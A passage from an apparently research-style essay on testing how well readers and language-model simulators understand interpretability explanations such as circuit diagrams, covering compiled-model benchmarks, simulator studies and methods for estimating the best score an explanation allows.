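The choice had already affected published results. The researchers who introduced ACDC treated the connection as part of the true circuit, but they tested three automated methods that used replacements from other inputs, or an approximation of them, so the methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the "true" circuit and adapted two of the methods to work on connections rather than whole components, all three recovered the revised circuit perfectly.

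A diagram with that arrow and one without it can therefore both be correct, so an experimenter who deletes the arrow to create a "less correct" version might not make the diagram any worse. The comprehension question "What happens if we cut this arrow?" also has no answer until the tester specifies what replaces the missing activity.

Questions about ordinary inputs and outputs don't have this problem, because the model gives 0.4 at the end of the example string whichever circuit the researchers prefer. So it seems best to vary correctness by changing what a diagram implies about outputs, as with the false label, and to use missing arrows only when the legend defines an arrow by a particular ablation.

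### How far the results would carry over

Compiled models are much simpler than the models people want to understand. *TracrBench* (2024) provides programs and the transformers compiled from them. Most of the programs contain only 3 to 10 RASP functions, though the longest has 43. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, about two per circuit. An attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes even after pruning. People who can read a diagram with two labelled parts may not be able to follow one that large.

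The weights of compiled models are also unrealistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their attention is always "hard", or all-or-nothing, whereas trained models usually spread it over many words. The InterpBench collection reduces this problem by retraining compiled models so that their weights look more natural while their components keep their roles, which makes them a better test for interpretability tools. Retraining makes little difference to readers, who never see the weights, and the experimenter would need to check that the retrained model still gives the program's answers on the test questions.

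The larger doubt is whether readers respond to an experimenter's errors as they would to the flaws in real circuit explanations. Experimenters choose mistakes that are convenient to study, such as a mislabeled box, but a real explanation can also leave out whatever makes the model choose the wrong name.

Experimenters might be able to vary correctness in a real model by using circuits that researchers have already measured. One group could see the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, and another could see the version that Zhang and colleagues extended to reproduce most of GPT-2 Small's errors. This would test whether readers benefit from the extra correctness. The extended diagram would be larger and harder to read, so a fair comparison would need a third group, who could see the original circuit plus random additions of a similar structure. If readers of the extended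 circuit did better than this third group on questions about the model's errors, the diagram's size couldn't be the reason.

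## Can a language model stand in for a perfect reader?

Language models can answer thousands of test questions cheaply, but their scores depend on how well they read and what they already know, as well as on the explanation. If a language model made almost no reading errors and relied only on the explanation, its score on the model key would be about the highest the explanation allows. Testers could then attribute any further shortfall among people to reader error.

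### What automated readers see and predict

Researchers usually call an automated reader a *simulator*. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used one to score descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 first wrote a short description of what makes a neuron active. The simulator then used this description to predict the neuron's activity on an evaluation text (Bau Lab, *Automated Interpretability*). The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activity. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly.

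*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) later tested these descriptions in other ways. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. *ADAG* still uses the same basic method to score its labels for groups in attribution graphs.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) replaces study participants with small machine-learning models called agents. For forward simulation, an agent receives an input and its explanation and predicts the explained model's output. It learns from examples that include the right answers, and its score is its accuracy on new examples.

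An agent trained like this doesn't have to understand the explanation. Like the regression in the lens model, it could learn to correct for a diagram with every sign reversed, and score 100%. Its accuracy measures how much information about the model someone could extract from the explanation, which may be far more than the explanation states correctly.

Language models can do the task without this training. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a classification task, usually with some examples of the classifier's outputs and explanations. The language model then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations, and was scored on the share it got right. Testing GPT-4o mini in 24,560 settings cost about $7.

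*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives its simulator a question, a model's answer and explanation, and a changed question. The simulator predicts which answer letter the model will choose for the changed question. Its instructions include a warning that the model makes mistakes, so always predicting the correct answer won't work.

### How simulators compare with people

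Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared their agents with people on three tasks. The human scores for the first task come from Hase and Bansal's study, and those for the other two come from groups of 20 crowd workers. SHAP, like LIME, scores how much each input matters, while Anchors gives conditions that are enough to produce the output.

| Task | Information shown | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
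| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict whether raising an input raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified the explanations that helped people most, but the gap between agents' and people's scores is a poor measure of misreading. In the first task, people scored 18 points below the agent with LIME and with Anchors, but they also scored 18 points below it when they had no explanation to misread.

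The agents in the first two tasks had 1,000 training examples, but this explains only part of the gap. With 16 examples, the agent in the first task still scored 12 to 13 points above people in all three conditions. In the second task, the gap was 30 points with LIME and 12 without an explanation, so trouble using LIME could account for some of the difference. Many participants, but not all, learned to use it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy as an estimate of human accuracy, and recommend agents only for choosing which explanations to test on people.

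Hong and Roth compared people with language-model judges question by question. The 60% agreement mentioned earlier was for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their results for the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, average about 57%, not much better than the 50% expected if both answered yes/no questions at random. When the follow-up question included an extra fact, GPT-4.1's agreement with people fell from 66% without explanations to 48% with them.

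A perfect reader should disagree with people wherever they misread, so low agreement with people isn't necessarily a fault in a model. It is a fault if the aim is to predict the result of a human study. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had that aim in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, which repeated a human study with seven language models as participants. In one version, the models rated explanations of an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, then predicted the app's output for new cases. The models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, although the results varied between models and depended on whether a model could see its earlier answers.

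A simulator that imitates people well will also imitate their reading errors, so its score can't serve as the ceiling. Testers therefore have to decide whether it should simulate a typical reader or a perfect one.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

*ConSim* found that explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini's scores when it could see the real class names. The researchers suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with six datasets, each with its own classifier: film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, news articles from AG News, biographies labelled by occupation from BIOS, and short texts labelled by emotion from Emotion and GoEmotions.

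The four simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. Each received three families of explanation:

- *Concepts* are patterns in the classifier's internal activity, which the prompt describes with lists of words and links to the classes they support or oppose.
- *Attributions* show how much each word in an example contributed to the output.
- *Rationales* are justifications of the output in ordinary sentences, written by a language model.

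Two baseline prompts contained no explanations. One had only the task description and class names, and the other added 20 texts with the classifier's outputs.

Simulators matched the classifier on more than 70% of texts in several datasets without seeing any explanations, examples or classifier outputs. Because the classifier was wrong on about half the texts, the simulators must have shared many of its mistakes.

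Explanations added little. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores were about 64% to 68% whatever the prompt contained, and concepts generally raised them by 1 to 3 points. Attributions helped only Qwen significantly, and rationales helped none of the three. Llama did worse with every type of explanation. Under any two prompts, a simulator gave the same answer 77% to 90% of the time.

On IMDB, every simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time with the most basic prompt, but matched the classifier on only about half the texts. The simulators seem to have been solving the task instead of simulating the classifier. Instructions to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator would otherwise give a different answer, generally lowered scores across the study.

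Very different explanations could lead to the same score. In one test, the simulator had to predict whether the classifier would label someone a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One method described a concept that supports "dentist", with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only a concept that opposes "dentist", with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

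Poché and colleagues caution that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where labels such as anger and annoyance are easy to confuse, which suggests that simulators use explanations more when they can't easily solve the task without them. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Larger models might follow explanations more closely, but they would also be better at solving the task unaided.

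### Why the score is hard to interpret

A simulator can misread a correct explanation or follow a wrong one, just as a person can. It can also match the model without using the explanation, especially if the two were trained on similar text. These effects can push its score above or below the ceiling.

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the model's answer on 60 of 100 two-option questions. A simulator ignores the explanation, relies on prior knowledge, and matches the model on 80. A person follows the explanation every time and scores 60. A tester who treats the simulator as a perfect reader will wrongly conclude that the person misread the explanation on 20 questions.

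A simulator's own errors can also make an explanation look worse than it is. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the reader scored 74 although the ceiling was 80. If that reader were a simulator, the tester would blame the explanation for 26 errors, though the explanation was wrong on only 20 questions.

Many studies therefore report the gain over a baseline without explanations, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* does. That study found that rewriting explanations more fluently with a language model did not necessarily improve predictions, so a gain seems to depend on more than fluency.

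A large gain can still mislead if the simulator is mainly answering more often. In one of Hong and Roth's comparisons, step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%, with unanswered questions counted as wrong. The judge went from answering 56.6% of the questions to 91.4%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If that accuracy had stayed at 84.3%, answering more often would have produced about 29 points of the 33-point gain.

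### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* also tested simulators with anonymous labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", to stop them from solving the task directly. A simulator with no examples or explanations then has to guess. In these tests, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o mini's scores.

But an explanation can help by revealing what the anonymous labels mean. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately empty explanation that named the class as its own concept. It paired "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon", which reveals the label's meaning without describing how the classifier recognises surgeons. With anonymous labels, this explanation scored 13.8 points higher than the baseline without explanations and 2.2 points higher than the best real concept method. When the simulator could see the real class names, the explanation made almost no difference.

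Removing the class names from the explanation wouldn't fully stop simulators from guessing the answer, because words like "scalpel" would still reveal it. Circuit diagrams have the same weakness, since a box labelled "say Austin" reveals what "City 1" stands for. The study recommends including the empty explanation as a baseline and choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from general knowledge. For circuits, a compiled model that counts unfamiliar letters would be a good choice.

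### Altering the explanation

The tester can also change the explanation so that it implies different answers, and check whether the simulator's answers change to match. For the invented fox diagram, the tester could show the simulator a second caption that replaces -es with -en. A simulator that follows the captions will complete "one box, two" with "boxes" under the original caption and "boxen" under the second, while one that relies on its knowledge of English will answer "boxes" both times.

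The altered caption is false about the model, so the tester has to score these answers against what each caption implies. The tester should also check that the answers change in the right way, since a simulator that switches to "box" has responded to the change but not as the altered caption implies.

This is a stronger check than swapping in another model's explanation for the same answer, as Mayne and colleagues did, because the swapped explanation may imply the same predictions. But a capable simulator might reject "boxen" as implausible, so it needs to be asked the same two separate questions as a person. A simulator that detects this obvious change may still miss a subtler one, such as a reversed arrow in a long chain.

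### Scoring the simulator against the explanation key

The most direct check is to score the simulator against the coders' explanation key, including silent items, before using it for anything else. This measures its reading errors the same way as a person's.

Once coders have written a key, though, the tester can find the ceiling on those questions by comparing the explanation key with the model key. The simulator becomes useful when there are too many questions for people to code. Suppose coders write the key for 200 questions drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, and the results are:

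| Comparison | Questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and explanation key | 200 coded | 95% |
| Explanation key and model | 200 coded | 68% |
| Simulator and model | 200 coded | 71% |
| Simulator and model | All 10,000 | 70% |

On the 200 coded questions, the simulator's score is 3 points higher than the explanation's per-item agreement. Subtracting those 3 points from the simulator's 70% score on the whole pool gives an estimated ceiling of 67%. The margin of error is about 3 points either way, compared with more than 6 for the coded questions alone.

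This works because the simulator's answers rarely differ from the key, so the correction varies little from one sample to another. If they differed on 40% of questions, the margin could grow to almost 9 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The coded questions must also be a random sample, because a simulator that reads short chains of arrows well may fail on long ones.

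Running the circuit directly avoids misreading and the influence of prior knowledge of English, but it may use information that readers don't have. For example, *ADAG*'s published diagram for the Dallas prompt shows only the 50 strongest links between groups and omits any group left without a link, while a program that runs the full circuit would use every link and group. A simulator can work from exactly the same page as a person, so it is better suited to checking what the page implies, provided it has first passed the test against the coders' key.
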